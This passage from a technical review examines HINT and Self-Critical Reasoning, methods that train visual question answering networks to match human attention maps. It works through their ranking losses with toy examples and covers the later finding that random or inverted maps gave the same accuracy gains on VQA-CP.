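In a misranked pair, $\alpha^{r'}$ is by definition the larger of the two, so the absolute value equals $\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}$. Correctly ranked pairs add nothing to the loss. Selvaraju and colleagues call this loss a variant of Weighted Approximate Rank Pairwise (WARP) loss, which is used to train ranking systems and weights errors by rank, but HINT's formula gives every misranked pair the same weight.

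Take the 100-cell map with mass 20 again and three boxes of 20 cells each. The network importances are invented:

| Box | Mass inside | $E_{\text{in}}$ | $E_{\text{out}}$ | Human score $s$ | Network importance $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 12 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.2 |
| Awning | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Pavement | 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

The person ranks the bananas first, the awning second and the pavement third. The network ranks the awning above the bananas, which adds $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ to the loss, and the pavement above the bananas, which adds $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. It ranks the awning above the pavement, as the person does, so this pair adds nothing. The total is 1.0.

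Written out, the loss is $(\alpha_{\text{awning}} - \alpha_{\text{bananas}}) + (\alpha_{\text{pavement}} - \alpha_{\text{bananas}})$. Its derivative is −2 with respect to the bananas' importance and +1 with respect to each of the other two. Training moves against the derivative, so it raises the bananas' importance and lowers the other two. It acts twice as strongly on the bananas because they are in two misranked pairs.

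If training could change the importances directly, a step of size 0.1 would move the bananas from 0.2 to 0.4, the awning from 0.9 to 0.8 and the pavement from 0.5 to 0.4, leaving a loss of 0.4. Two more steps would bring the bananas and the awning to 0.6 each, with the pavement still at 0.4. The ranking loss would then be zero and have no further effect. The bananas would only be tied with the awning, because the formula doesn't require the preferred box to score higher by any margin.

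Wu and Mooney consider the exact human order an unnecessary constraint. Their version picks the six boxes with the highest human scores and requires only that the most influential of these six has at least as much influence as every box outside the group. This removes comparisons among background boxes and works with sources that give no ranking, such as written explanations that name the relevant objects.

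The looser rule can also miss errors. In the example above, a group of two would contain the bananas and the awning. The awning already has more influence than the pavement, so this loss is zero, and the network can keep relying on the awning. Wu and Mooney accept that the group may contain irrelevant objects, and assume only that it includes the most relevant one.

### The gradient of a gradient

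The importances depend on the network's weights, so training changes them by adjusting the weights. This requires computing how each importance would change if a weight changed. Since the importance is itself a gradient, this means taking a gradient of a gradient.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the step. Let a box have a single feature $p$, and let the score be:

$$o = w_2 \max(0,\, w_1 p)$$

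The hidden unit is active when $w_1 p$ is positive. The score is then $w_1 w_2 p$, and its gradient with respect to the feature is $\alpha = w_1 w_2$. For the second gradient, differentiate this product with respect to each weight:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial w_1} = w_2, \qquad \frac{\partial \alpha}{\partial w_2} = w_1$$

So a loss on $\alpha$ changes both weights. For example, if $p = 1$, $w_1 = 0.5$ and $w_2 = 0.4$, the banana box has its importance of 0.2. The derivative of the ranking loss with respect to this importance was −2, so a step of size 0.1 adds $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ to $w_1$ and $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$ to $w_2$. The weights become 0.58 and 0.50, and the importance rises to 0.29.

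If the unit is inactive, the score is zero for all nearby values of $p$, so the importance and both second derivatives are zero too. The ranking loss therefore can't activate the unit, however wrong the order of the boxes is. A large network has many units that are active for some boxes and inactive for others, so the loss can usually still change some weights, but inactive units limit which weights a given example can change.

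The feature $p$ doesn't appear in $\alpha = w_1 w_2$, so the gradient is the same for any value of $p$ as long as the same units stay active. *Choose Your Neuron* suggests that this helps explain why importances vary little between images of one class. In an animal classifier, the importances of the internal units had an average rank correlation of 0.82 between two images of the same species, compared with 0.08 between images of different species.

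In UpDn, a box's importance depends on the attention layer and all the layers after it, so HINT updates all of them. Attention supervision, by contrast, did not update $v$ in the toy model of bananas and awning. Selvaraju and colleagues think HINT should work where attention supervision failed because it updates all these layers and because gradients are more faithful.

The extra computation is modest. The training step uses second derivatives, but only multiplied by a list of numbers that measure how much the loss changes with each importance. Neural network software can compute this product without building the full table of second derivatives, which would have one entry for every combination of feature and weight and be far too large for a real network. PyTorch, which Selvaraju and colleagues used, has this function built in. According to Ying and colleagues, supervising plain gradients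 takes one additional forward and backward pass per step.

### The task loss and the training settings

The full loss in the published paper adds the ordinary loss for right answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HINT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$$

For question answering, Selvaraju and colleagues set $\lambda = 10$. They include the task loss so that the network can still answer questions. In an earlier preprint, they say they also needed it to keep training stable.

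In the preprint's tests of different values of $\lambda$, accuracy on VQA-CP peaked at 10 and was about 6 to 8 points lower at 1, 100 and 1,000. At 100 and 1,000 it was close to that of the untuned network, as one would expect when the ranking loss has little weight. Ranking 20 boxes instead of 36 lowered accuracy by only about half a point.

It is not entirely clear what $\lambda$ multiplied in those tests. The preprint's appendix describes it as the strength of a term that keeps the tuned weights close to the pretrained ones, to avoid "arbitrary scaling of the learned weights". Neither version's equations contain such a term. The cosine loss in *Choose Your Neuron* does not constrain the size of the weights, so that paper adds a similar term, which penalises the new weights for moving away from the average of the existing ones. The test results fit either description of $\lambda$, because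 a very strong pull towards the pretrained weights would also bring back the untuned network.

Others who trained networks with HINT used quite different balances:

| | Weight of ranking loss | Weight of task loss | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selvaraju and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 0.00002 |

The ranking loss counts 20 times as much relative to the task loss in the second row as in the first. Shrestha and colleagues first trained UpDn for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and then fine-tuned it in batches of 384 examples. Ying and colleagues searched separately for the best ranking-loss weight and settled on 0.001 with UpDn. They used 0.000001 with LXMERT, a Transformer that takes the same kind of boxes as input.

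These numbers aren't strictly comparable. Summing the loss over all 630 pairs makes it much larger than averaging does, and its size also depends on whether the program differentiates the raw score or the probability. Still, a range this wide suggests that the weight has to be found by trial for each network, and that a replication could fail because of the weight alone.

Another choice is which examples to fine-tune on. Only a small part of the data has human maps, and the ranking loss is undefined for the rest. For VQAv2, Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the task loss to examples without a map. Shrestha and colleagues used only examples with maps, on both VQAv2 and VQA-CP, to treat the two datasets the same way. This difference affected the results on VQAv2.

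### How the ranking loss can fall without fixing the order

The loss has a limit that follows from its formula. It is not a finding of Selvaraju and colleagues. Multiply every importance by the same factor $c$ between 0 and 1. The order of the boxes stays the same, so the set $S$ of misranked pairs does too, and each difference shrinks by $c$:

$$\sum_{(r',r)\in S} \left|c\,\alpha^{r'} - c\,\alpha^{r}\right| = c\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

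With $c = 0.1$, the importances in the example become 0.02, 0.09 and 0.05. The network still ranks the awning and the pavement above the bananas, but the loss drops from 1.0 to 0.1. With $c = 0$, the network ignores the image completely and the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

This wouldn't matter much if training always corrected the order first. In the example, the three importances changed directly, and their sum stayed at 1.6 because each misranked pair raises one box's importance and lowers another's by the same amount. But real networks use the same weights for all boxes, so adjusting the importance of one box can also change the others, and the sum may not stay constant.

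In the toy model, the importance of region $i$ is $v\alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight and $v$ sets how much the image influences the answer. When $v$ is positive, the ranking loss is $v$ times a sum of positive differences in attention weight, one for each misranked pair. Its derivative with respect to $v$ is therefore positive while any pair is misranked, so training lowers $v$. Once the order is right, the derivative is zero. So in this model the ranking loss can reduce the image's influence but never increase it. The network started with $v$ at 0.01 and needed $v$ above 2 to answer "green".

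The same argument applies to the last layer of UpDn, if one takes the score before the final function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Let $w$ be the weights that connect the last hidden layer to the correct answer. The score is linear in $w$, so halving $w$ halves every importance and with it the ranking loss. For any loss that scales in this way:

$$w \cdot \nabla_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$$

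The right-hand side is positive whenever a pair is misranked, so a small step against the gradient shortens $w$. The same step can also improve the order by changing the direction of $w$ or by updating the earlier layers. Both weights grew in the hidden-unit example, but that example involved only one box. Across all boxes, the ranking loss always pushes the overall size of $w$ down.

A cosine loss doesn't have this problem, because shrinking all the importances by the same factor leaves it unchanged. In the example, the cosine between the network's importances and the human scores is 0.67, and it is still 0.67 after all the importances shrink to a tenth. Wu and Mooney's group-based ranking loss does have the problem, since it also adds up differences between sensitivities.

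The task loss is therefore the only part of HINT's published formula that keeps the network sensitive to the image. As in the toy model, this effect is weakest on questions where the language prior is strongest, which are the questions where HINT is most needed.

Comparing the average size of the importances before and after training would show whether they really shrink. Selvaraju and colleagues compare network and human importance by rank correlation, which does not detect a change that affects all boxes equally. Ross and colleagues point out that their penalty makes all gradients small when applied to every input instead of only the irrelevant ones, and that this alone can help a network generalise. If HINT also shrinks gradients, a gain in accuracy could come partly from that, whatever the human maps contain.

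## 2019: what HINT changed in accuracy, explanations and trust

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, where following the language prior lowers accuracy, and on VQAv2, where it raises accuracy. They trained a separate UpDn network on each dataset and then fine-tuned it with human maps. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies the same way, except that they applied the ranking loss to the attention weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Adversarial regularisation, an earlier method that doesn't use human maps, alters the question vector so that a second network can't predict the answer from it.

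| System | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQAv2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
| UpDn + attention supervision | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| UpDn + adversarial regularisation | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 | 62.75 |
| UpDn + HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |

With maps for about 6% of the data, HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 7.2 points, a record at the time. Attention supervision with the same maps did not improve overall accuracy.

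### Most of the gain is on yes/no questions

HINT gained 22.1 points on yes/no questions and 2.9 on "other" questions, such as those about colours or objects, and lost 1.4 on questions that ask for a number. The published scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 56% are "other". So yes/no questions contribute about 6.4 points to the overall gain and "other" questions about 1.6. (These add up to slightly more than 7.2 because the base network's scores by type average to 38.9, not the reported 39.49.)

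Yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP is a poor guide to whether a network uses the image. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the answer frequencies for each question type are roughly inverted between training and test, so if "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is usual in the test. They wrote a program that ignores the image, looks up how common each answer was in training, and guesses at random with the odds inverted. It scored 83% on yes/no questions, compared with HINT's 67%.

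UpDn's 45% is about five points below chance, so a network could gain that much just by no longer relying on the prior. The rest of HINT's gain may come from better use of the image after tuning, or the network may already have extracted the right information, which then had more influence once the prior was weaker. The network could also have learned to avoid answers that were common in training. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

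Teney and colleagues recommend judging methods only on "other" questions, which have so many possible answers that the inverted guesser scored almost zero on them. HINT beats attention supervision by only 0.9 points on these questions, compared with 24 points on yes/no questions. Even its 2.9-point gain over the base network, UpDn, is uncertain, because UpDn scores differ between research groups. Teney and colleagues' own UpDn reached 44.0%, and Wu and Mooney's reached 46.1%, slightly more than HINT's 45.9%.

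Later methods have far surpassed HINT's overall score. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (2026) lists five methods from 2023 to 2025, most of them explicitly built on UpDn, that score 59–62% on VQA-CP. Progress since HINT has been much slower on "other" questions, where the five score between 45.5% and 50.4%. The comparison also gives VQAv2 scores for four of them, all below plain UpDn's 63.5%.

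### What else could explain the accuracy gain

VQA-CP has no official validation set, and Teney and colleagues found that most researchers tuned their methods on the test questions. Selvaraju and colleagues probably did the same with HINT. In their preprint, they compared four task-loss weights, and the best gave an accuracy of 47.7%, the same as the headline test score. The other three did much worse, so a researcher who had to choose a weight without seeing test scores could easily have missed most of the gain.

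Some of HINT's gain may also come from which training questions have human maps. Teney and colleagues noticed that this subset has answer frequencies closer to those of the test set than the full training set does. Fine-tuning on it could therefore teach a network something about the test answers, whatever the maps contain. They did not measure this effect, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gain, since attention supervision should have benefited from the same effect and did not improve the overall score.

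On VQAv2, HINT's published gain is only half a point, compared with 0.4 points for attention supervision. Both networks received extra training on questions and answers without maps, which may account for most of the improvement. The preprint had instead reported a fall from 62.85% to 62.35%. When Shrestha and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy rose slightly if they fine-tuned on the whole training set but fell steadily if they used only the examples with maps.

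Selvaraju and colleagues call HINT the first method to improve on both benchmarks at once. But they trained a separate network for each benchmark, so these results don't show that any single network improved on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Teney and colleagues suggest checking this by holding back 8,000 VQA-CP training questions and testing the same network on those as well.

### Fewer maps and fewer boxes

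Selvaraju and colleagues also varied how many human-marked maps they used in training. Maps for 1.5% of the VQA data, a quarter of those they had, raised VQA-CP accuracy by 5 points. The rest added only about two more. They thought more maps could raise accuracy further, but the returns were already diminishing.

In the preprint, applying the ranking loss to only 5 boxes per image raised accuracy from 39.5% to 41.4%. Accuracy reached 43.4% with 10 boxes and 47.7% with all 36.

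### Image captions

The captioning experiments used two splits of the COCO photographs into training and test sets. In the standard split, the training and test pictures are alike. In the robust split, the test pictures combine objects differently from the training pictures, which penalises a network that mentions an object only because it usually accompanies another. The experiments measured caption quality with CIDEr, which counts the word sequences a caption shares with human captions and gives rare ones more weight.

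HINT had very little effect on the captions. It lowered CIDEr from 1.06 to 1.04 on the standard split and raised it from 0.90 to 0.92 on the robust split, though the preprint reports no change there.

The heat maps changed more visibly. In a picture with a giraffe and a zebra, the base network's heat map for "zebra" covered the giraffe and vice versa, and HINT corrected this. Selvaraju and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate the method, so we can't judge from them how common the improvement is.

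### Agreement with human maps

To measure agreement across many images, Selvaraju and colleagues ranked the boxes by how important each was to the network for the correct answer, then compared that ranking with the human one. For captions, they derived the "human" ranking from object outlines.

| Network | Rank correlation before HINT | After HINT |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on VQAv2 | −0.007 | 0.18 |
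| Questions, trained on VQA-CP | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Captions, robust division | 0.008 | 0.17 |

The first row is from the published paper and the second from another version of it. Before HINT, the networks' rankings were unrelated to the human ones. The ranking loss trains the networks to match the human rankings, so an increase in agreement mainly shows that the training worked and carried over to new examples.

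It carried over weakly. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.18 means that the network and the person put about 56% of box pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.06 means about 52%. Many pairs compare two pieces of background, where the human order is mostly noise, so even a well-grounded network would not have a correlation close to 1.

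HINT raised accuracy by seven points for the network trained on VQA-CP, but agreement changed little. On VQAv2, agreement rose more but accuracy barely changed. If better agreement caused the accuracy gain, one would expect the opposite pattern. The comparison is complicated, however, because Selvaraju and colleagues measured agreement on the test portion of VQA-CP, which includes questions from the VQAv2 training set. Unless they removed these questions, the network tuned on VQAv2 had already trained on some of the maps used to test it.

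They also checked the attention weights, which HINT doesn't train directly. For the network trained on VQA-CP, they divided the area shared by the highest-scoring box and a human map by the total area the two cover. This overlap rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The maps came from a different dataset, collected by Park and colleagues in 2018, so the improvement isn't specific to the annotators of VQA-HAT, although the overlap is still a measure of plausibility.

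### The occlusion test

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues blanked out the features of one box at a time and recorded how much the score of the network's answer changed. They then ranked the boxes by this change. The rank correlation was 0.10 with a ranking by attention weights and 0.48 with a ranking by gradients.

This is good evidence that gradients describe UpDn's behaviour better than attention weights do, which supports using gradients as a training target. But a correlation of 0.48 is far from perfect. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that HINT ensures the network really uses the regions people marked. That claim is too strong, because a network could learn to produce gradients that rank regions as people do while its answers still depended on other boxes.

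The experiment compares two kinds of explanation and doesn't measure what HINT changed. Measuring that would require running the occlusion test before and after tuning to see whether blanking out the marked boxes affects the answers more after tuning. The paper doesn't report this comparison. In later experiments with related methods, Dembinsky and colleagues found that faithfulness doesn't reliably improve when explanations become more plausible.

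HINT's agreement scores can't fill the gap, because they use the gradient for the correct answer even when the network gives a different one. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels to test faithfulness, since an explanation should account for a wrong answer just as well as a right one.

### The trust studies

Selvaraju and colleagues then asked people which network's explanations they found more reasonable. In the main study, 42 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph with its correct caption, such as one about a bathroom with a large clock face on the mirror. They were also shown, in random order, two heat maps for one word of the caption ("clock"), one from the base network and one from the network tuned with HINT. They rated the two networks as equally reasonable, or one as slightly or clearly more reasonable.

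The study collected five ratings for each of 200 pairs. Workers preferred HINT in 49.9% of ratings and the base network in 33.1%, and the other 17% were ties. Excluding ties, workers preferred HINT about 60% of the time.

In a smaller study of attention maps for questions, ten people rated each of 100 examples. They found HINT more trustworthy in 31% of responses and the base network more trustworthy in 16.5%, so they had no preference in about half.

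Workers rated heat maps for the correct caption, even if the network would have written a different one. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this design so that a more accurate network would not have an advantage simply for being right. But it also kept workers from using the explanations to spot mistakes, which is one of the main reasons to want explanations.

The preference is to be expected, because HINT had trained the caption network to rank boxes on the named object highest, and a worker who sees the word "clock" will naturally prefer the heat map that covers the clock. The preference is evidence that the explanations look plausible, but workers would have the same preference if the network wrote "clock" mainly because the caption already mentioned a bathroom.

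Selvaraju and colleagues say that HINT makes the model more trustworthy, but they measured how much people trusted it, and people can trust a model more than it deserves. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models that explain their own answers, cites two 2026 studies in which people often found the explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. More convincing explanations could therefore make errors harder to notice.

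### Self-Critical Reasoning

Wu and Mooney built on HINT later in 2019 with Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), which relaxes the ranking and adds a penalty for wrong answers. Let $S(a, i)$ be the sensitivity of answer $a$ to box $i$, the same sum of gradients as in HINT but taken from the answer's probability. Let $a^*$ be the correct answer and $G$ the group of six boxes that people consider most relevant. The first loss is:

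$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{infl}} = \min_{i \in G} \sum_{j \notin G} \max\big(S(a^*, j) - S(a^*, i),\, 0\big)$$

For each box in the group, the sum measures how far boxes outside the group exceed it in total. The minimum is the smallest of these totals, and we can call the box that has it $i^*$.

The second loss involves the set $B$ of up to five wrong answers that the network scores above the correct one:

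$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{a \in B} w(a)\,\big(S(a, i^*) - S(a^*, i^*)\big)$$

The weight $w(a)$ is larger for wrong answers whose meaning is further from the correct one. In an invented example for the man eating a banana, the banana box has a sensitivity of 0.9 for "hot dog" and 0.6 for "banana". If $w$ is 0.5, the loss is 0.15. Training lowers the sensitivity for "hot dog" and raises the one for "banana". At 0.2 and 0.6, the loss is −0.2, and training keeps widening the gap until "banana" outscores "hot dog" and the wrong answer drops out of $B$. Once the gap is negative, shrinking all the sensitivities would increase the loss, so this loss doesn't share the weakness of HINT's ranking loss.

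One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS 2019, where it was published, objected that this makes little sense for a question like "What color is the person's shirt?". Every colour answer, right or wrong, depends on the shirt, so "red" should respond to that region even when the shirt is blue. Another reviewer thought it was a strong assumption that one prominent object is enough to answer a question. Both raised their scores after the authors replied.

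Wu and Mooney formed the group $G$ in three ways. One used the VQA-HAT maps. Another used VQA-X, a dataset in which people justify answers in writing, and matched the nouns in each justification to the detected objects. The last took the nouns from the question and answer alone, which requires no extra human annotation. The SCR scores are averages over three training runs:

| System | Source of regions | VQA-CP, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQAv2, all |
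|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | – | 39.7 | 42.7 | 11.9 | 46.1 | 63.5 |
| HINT (preprint) | VQA-HAT | 47.7 | 70.0 | 10.7 | 46.3 | 62.5 |
| SCR | Question and answer | 48.5 | 70.4 | 10.4 | 47.3 | 62.3 |
| SCR | VQA-HAT | 49.2 | 71.6 | 10.7 | 47.5 | 62.2 |
| SCR | VQA-X | 49.5 | 72.4 | 10.9 | 48.0 | 62.2 |

As with HINT, most of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where the best version gained 30 points, compared with two on "other" questions. Accuracy on number questions fell slightly. Wu and Mooney explain that counting requires all the relevant objects, while their losses concentrate on one. They describe the results on VQAv2 as competitive, though all three versions lost more than a point.

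Most of the accuracy gain came from the relaxed ranking. With VQA-X and only the first loss, accuracy reached 47.8%, and the penalty on wrong answers added 1.7 points. So a group of six unordered boxes worked about as well as HINT's full ranking, although the two used different annotations.

Wu and Mooney also measured how often the network gives a wrong answer that is more sensitive to $i^*$ than the correct answer is. With VQA-HAT, this fell from 35.5% of test questions to 20.4%. Part of the fall occurred because the network gave fewer wrong answers overall. But the share also fell among wrong answers alone, from roughly 59% to 40%, so the sensitivities did change. This isn't an independent test of what the answers depend on, because the second loss directly trains the quantity being measured and the measure relies on gradients.

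The version without human annotation gives the best evidence of how much human maps add. Its groups contained only 54% of the objects in the VQA-HAT groups, yet it gained 8.8 points, compared with 9.5 for VQA-HAT. Small design choices can matter as much as this 0.7-point difference. Changing the group size from six boxes to ten, for example, lowered the gain by 0.9 points. Wu and Mooney present the result as an advantage of their method, since it works without expensive annotation. It also raises the question of whether the regions need to be relevant at all. Neither they nor Selvaraju and colleagues tested this with random maps, but Shrestha and colleagues did a year later.

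## 2020: wrong and random maps give the same accuracy gain

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the HINT and SCR training with maps that were wrong on purpose. If the networks improve because they learn which regions matter, wrong maps should remove the improvement. They fine-tuned UpDn with four kinds of importance scores:

- **Human:** scores from VQA-HAT for HINT, and from the written justifications in VQA-X for SCR.
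- **Inverted:** each human score $s$ becomes $1 - s$, so the box that people marked most heavily ranks last.
- **Fixed random:** each box gets a random number between 0 and 1, which stays the same throughout training.
- **Changing random:** each box gets a new random number in every epoch.

In the earlier example, the bananas, awning and pavement had human scores of 0.86, 0.50 and 0.17. Inverting these gives 0.14, 0.50 and 0.83. The network's importances were 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, so it ranks the bananas last, as the inverted map requires. Its only error is ranking the awning above the pavement, which gives a loss of 0.4. Training on this map moves importance from the awning to the pavement but does not raise the importance of the bananas.

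Changing random scores give the network no stable order to learn. In any epoch, each pair of boxes has an even chance of counting as misranked, so HINT's ranking loss averages out to half the sum of all the differences:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}\big] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left|\alpha^{r'} - \alpha^{r}\right|$$

For the three boxes, that is half of 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7. The average is zero only if every box has the same importance. So these runs simply penalise the network for being more sensitive to some regions than to others. (This follows from the formula. Shrestha and colleagues did not derive it or measure the size of the gradients.)

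The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent:

| Scores used in training | HINT, VQA-CP | SCR, VQA-CP | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Changing random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, HINT gained 8.1 points with human maps and 7.9 with inverted ones. SCR scored 0.1 points higher with inverted maps than with human ones.

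### Are the networks really the same?

To check whether such small differences could be due to chance, Shrestha and colleagues drew 5,000 non-overlapping subsets of the test questions and averaged each subset's accuracy over the five runs. They compared the accuracies for the different kinds of scores with Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets of values to vary by different amounts. The p-values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 for HINT and from 0.4 to 1.0 for SCR, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Every tuned network differed significantly from the untuned one.

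The largest difference in accuracy between the networks is 0.2 points, so any effect of the content of the human maps on overall accuracy is tiny compared with the eight-point gain. A high p-value alone wouldn't prove that two networks are equally accurate.

Two networks can have the same accuracy and still get different questions right, so Shrestha and colleagues also counted the questions on which both networks were right or both were wrong. The HINT network trained on human maps matched those trained on wrong maps on 89.7–91.9% of questions. The researchers conclude that the networks don't work in fundamentally different ways.

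The networks trained on wrong maps agreed with each other more often, on 93.9–96.9% of questions. Human maps therefore seem to have changed some answers, making nearly equal numbers better and worse. It's hard to say how many, because the paper doesn't report the overlap between two runs with the same human maps. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a match.

### Forgetting the language prior

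Shrestha and colleagues think the training works by disturbing the language prior. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test, so weakening the habit of answering "no" raises the test score whether or not the network uses the image better. In their runs, HINT with human maps raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but on "other" questions only from 47.2% to 47.5%.

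Accuracy on the training data fell at the same time, from 84.0% for untuned UpDn to 73.9% after HINT with human maps and 71–72% after HINT with wrong maps. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a network that had really learned to use the image would do well on both training and test questions.

That argument is weaker than the random-map result. The prior helps on the training questions, so a network that stopped using it could lose training accuracy even if it used the image better. Some of the 84% also probably comes from memorised answers, since the UpDn that Teney and colleagues trained on VQA-CP reached only 64.7% on questions they had held back from the training set.

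The loss on VQAv2 is better evidence, because those test questions are new to the network but have familiar answer frequencies. Shrestha and colleagues found that HINT with human maps lost 3.1 points there, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues had published a small gain. The results differ because only Selvaraju and colleagues also tuned on the VQAv2 examples without maps, which make up more than 90% of the data. Training on these examples probably preserved the prior, which is useful on VQAv2.

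Shrestha and colleagues' comparison doesn't include a run that trains the network on the mapped examples with the task loss alone. Without it, we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy on VQAv2, or of the gain on VQA-CP, comes from tuning on a small, unrepresentative subset.

### A loss that needs no maps

If disturbing the prior is enough, a method that ignores image regions altogether should work as well. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the task loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

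$$L = \text{BCE}\big(P(\mathcal{A}), \mathcal{A}_{gt}\big) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}\big(P(\mathcal{A}), \mathbf{0}\big)$$

$P(\mathcal{A})$ is the list of the network's scores for all candidate answers, $\mathcal{A}_{gt}$ is the list of correct scores, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for scores between 0 and 1. For an answer with score $p$, the second term is $-\log(1-p)$. This is 0.11 for a score of 0.1 and 2.30 for a score of 0.9, so the term penalizes confident answers most, even when they are correct.

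With this loss on a fixed 1% of the training data, UpDn reached 48.9% on VQA-CP, slightly more than with HINT. It reached 48.5% when the 1% changed every epoch and 48.2% with all the data. On VQAv2 it scored 62.4–62.6%, below untuned UpDn but above every version of HINT and SCR in the table.

The size of the subset made little difference, partly because Shrestha and colleagues raised the learning rate in inverse proportion to it. Training on 1% of the data took a hundredth as many steps per epoch, but each step was a hundred times as large.

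The formula suggests one way the loss could weaken a prior. The loss pushes down each answer's raw score (before it is scaled to between 0 and 1) in proportion to $p$. If the network gives "no" 0.8 and "yes" 0.2, the loss pushes "no" down four times as hard as "yes".

But this can't be the whole explanation. If training fully minimized the loss, each score would equal its old target divided by $1 + \lambda$. All scores would shrink by the same factor, and "no" would still have the highest score. The gain must therefore depend on stopping early (Shrestha and colleagues report the eighth epoch) or on how weights shared between questions change.

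The experiment shows that a network can gain eight or nine points on VQA-CP without any information about regions, but not that HINT works by the same mechanism. The paper doesn't report how much the two methods' answers overlap. Training HINT with random maps gives more direct evidence against its explanation, because only the maps change.

### Effects on the explanations

Shrestha and colleagues also proposed a measure of grounding called "correctly predicted but improperly grounded" (CPIG). For each question a network answers correctly, they find the box to which the answer is most sensitive. If that box is not among the three that people consider most relevant, the answer counts as improperly grounded. CPIG is the percentage of correct answers that are improperly grounded, so lower is better. The table shows CPIG and the rank correlation between network and human importance for networks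 trained on VQA-CP. The CPIG values come from the published version of Shrestha and colleagues' paper.

| Network | CPIG (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 71.6 | 0.011 |
| HINT, human maps | 70.2 | 0.102 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 79.5 | −0.005 |
| HINT, fixed random maps | 75.2 | 0.051 |
| HINT, changing random maps | 75.9 | 0.057 |
| Zeroing loss, 1% of data | 82.5 | −0.105 |

The network tuned with human maps did best on both measures, but 70% of its correct answers were still improperly grounded, only 1.3 points better than UpDn without tuning.

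The 70% figure is less bad than it sounds, because with 36 boxes, a network whose most influential box was chosen at random would have a CPIG of about 92%. Boxes also overlap, so the fourth-ranked box may contain the same bananas as the first. However, a different measure gives a similar result. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) checked whether UpDn relied on the relevant objects in VQA-CP. UpDn answered 14.2% of questions correctly with good grounding and 36.2% correctly with bad grounding, so about 72% of its correct answers were badly grounded.

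Random maps are a better comparison than untuned UpDn for isolating the effect of the maps' content. Tuning with HINT made CPIG about four points worse with random maps and slightly better with human maps. Human maps therefore beat random maps by about five points of CPIG, and inverted maps by nine. Accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points across the three kinds of map.

The study therefore refutes the claim that HINT and SCR gain accuracy on VQA-CP because people marked the right regions. For HINT, it still supports the claim that human maps affect the explanations. For SCR, the evidence for that claim is mixed. Human scores gave the lowest CPIG, 80.2% compared with 81.3% for UpDn, but inverted scores gave a higher rank correlation (0.058) than human scores did (0.034), which Shrestha and colleagues call surprising.

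The study also doesn't show whether the answers came to depend more on the marked regions. CPIG and the rank correlation both use gradients, which HINT trains directly, and Shrestha and colleagues don't report testing whether hiding the boxes changed the answers.

Individual heat maps can't settle this either. In one example, networks trained on inverted and random maps correctly answered "surfing" when asked what a swimmer was doing, although the image regions that most influenced their answers didn't include the swimmer. Shrestha and colleagues warn that one can find pictures to support either conclusion.

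### Why VQA-CP rewards guessing

Part of the problem is the benchmark, VQA-CP. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues objected to three common practices: exploiting knowledge of how VQA-CP was built, tuning methods on its test questions, and retraining on VQAv2 to check performance on familiar data. They built deliberately useless methods to show how much these practices can inflate a score.

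One method blocks a trained UpDn network's highest-scoring answer. Because the most common training answer is rarely the most common test answer, this raised test accuracy on yes/no questions from 43% to 82%. On held-out training questions, overall accuracy fell from 64.7% to 30.9%.

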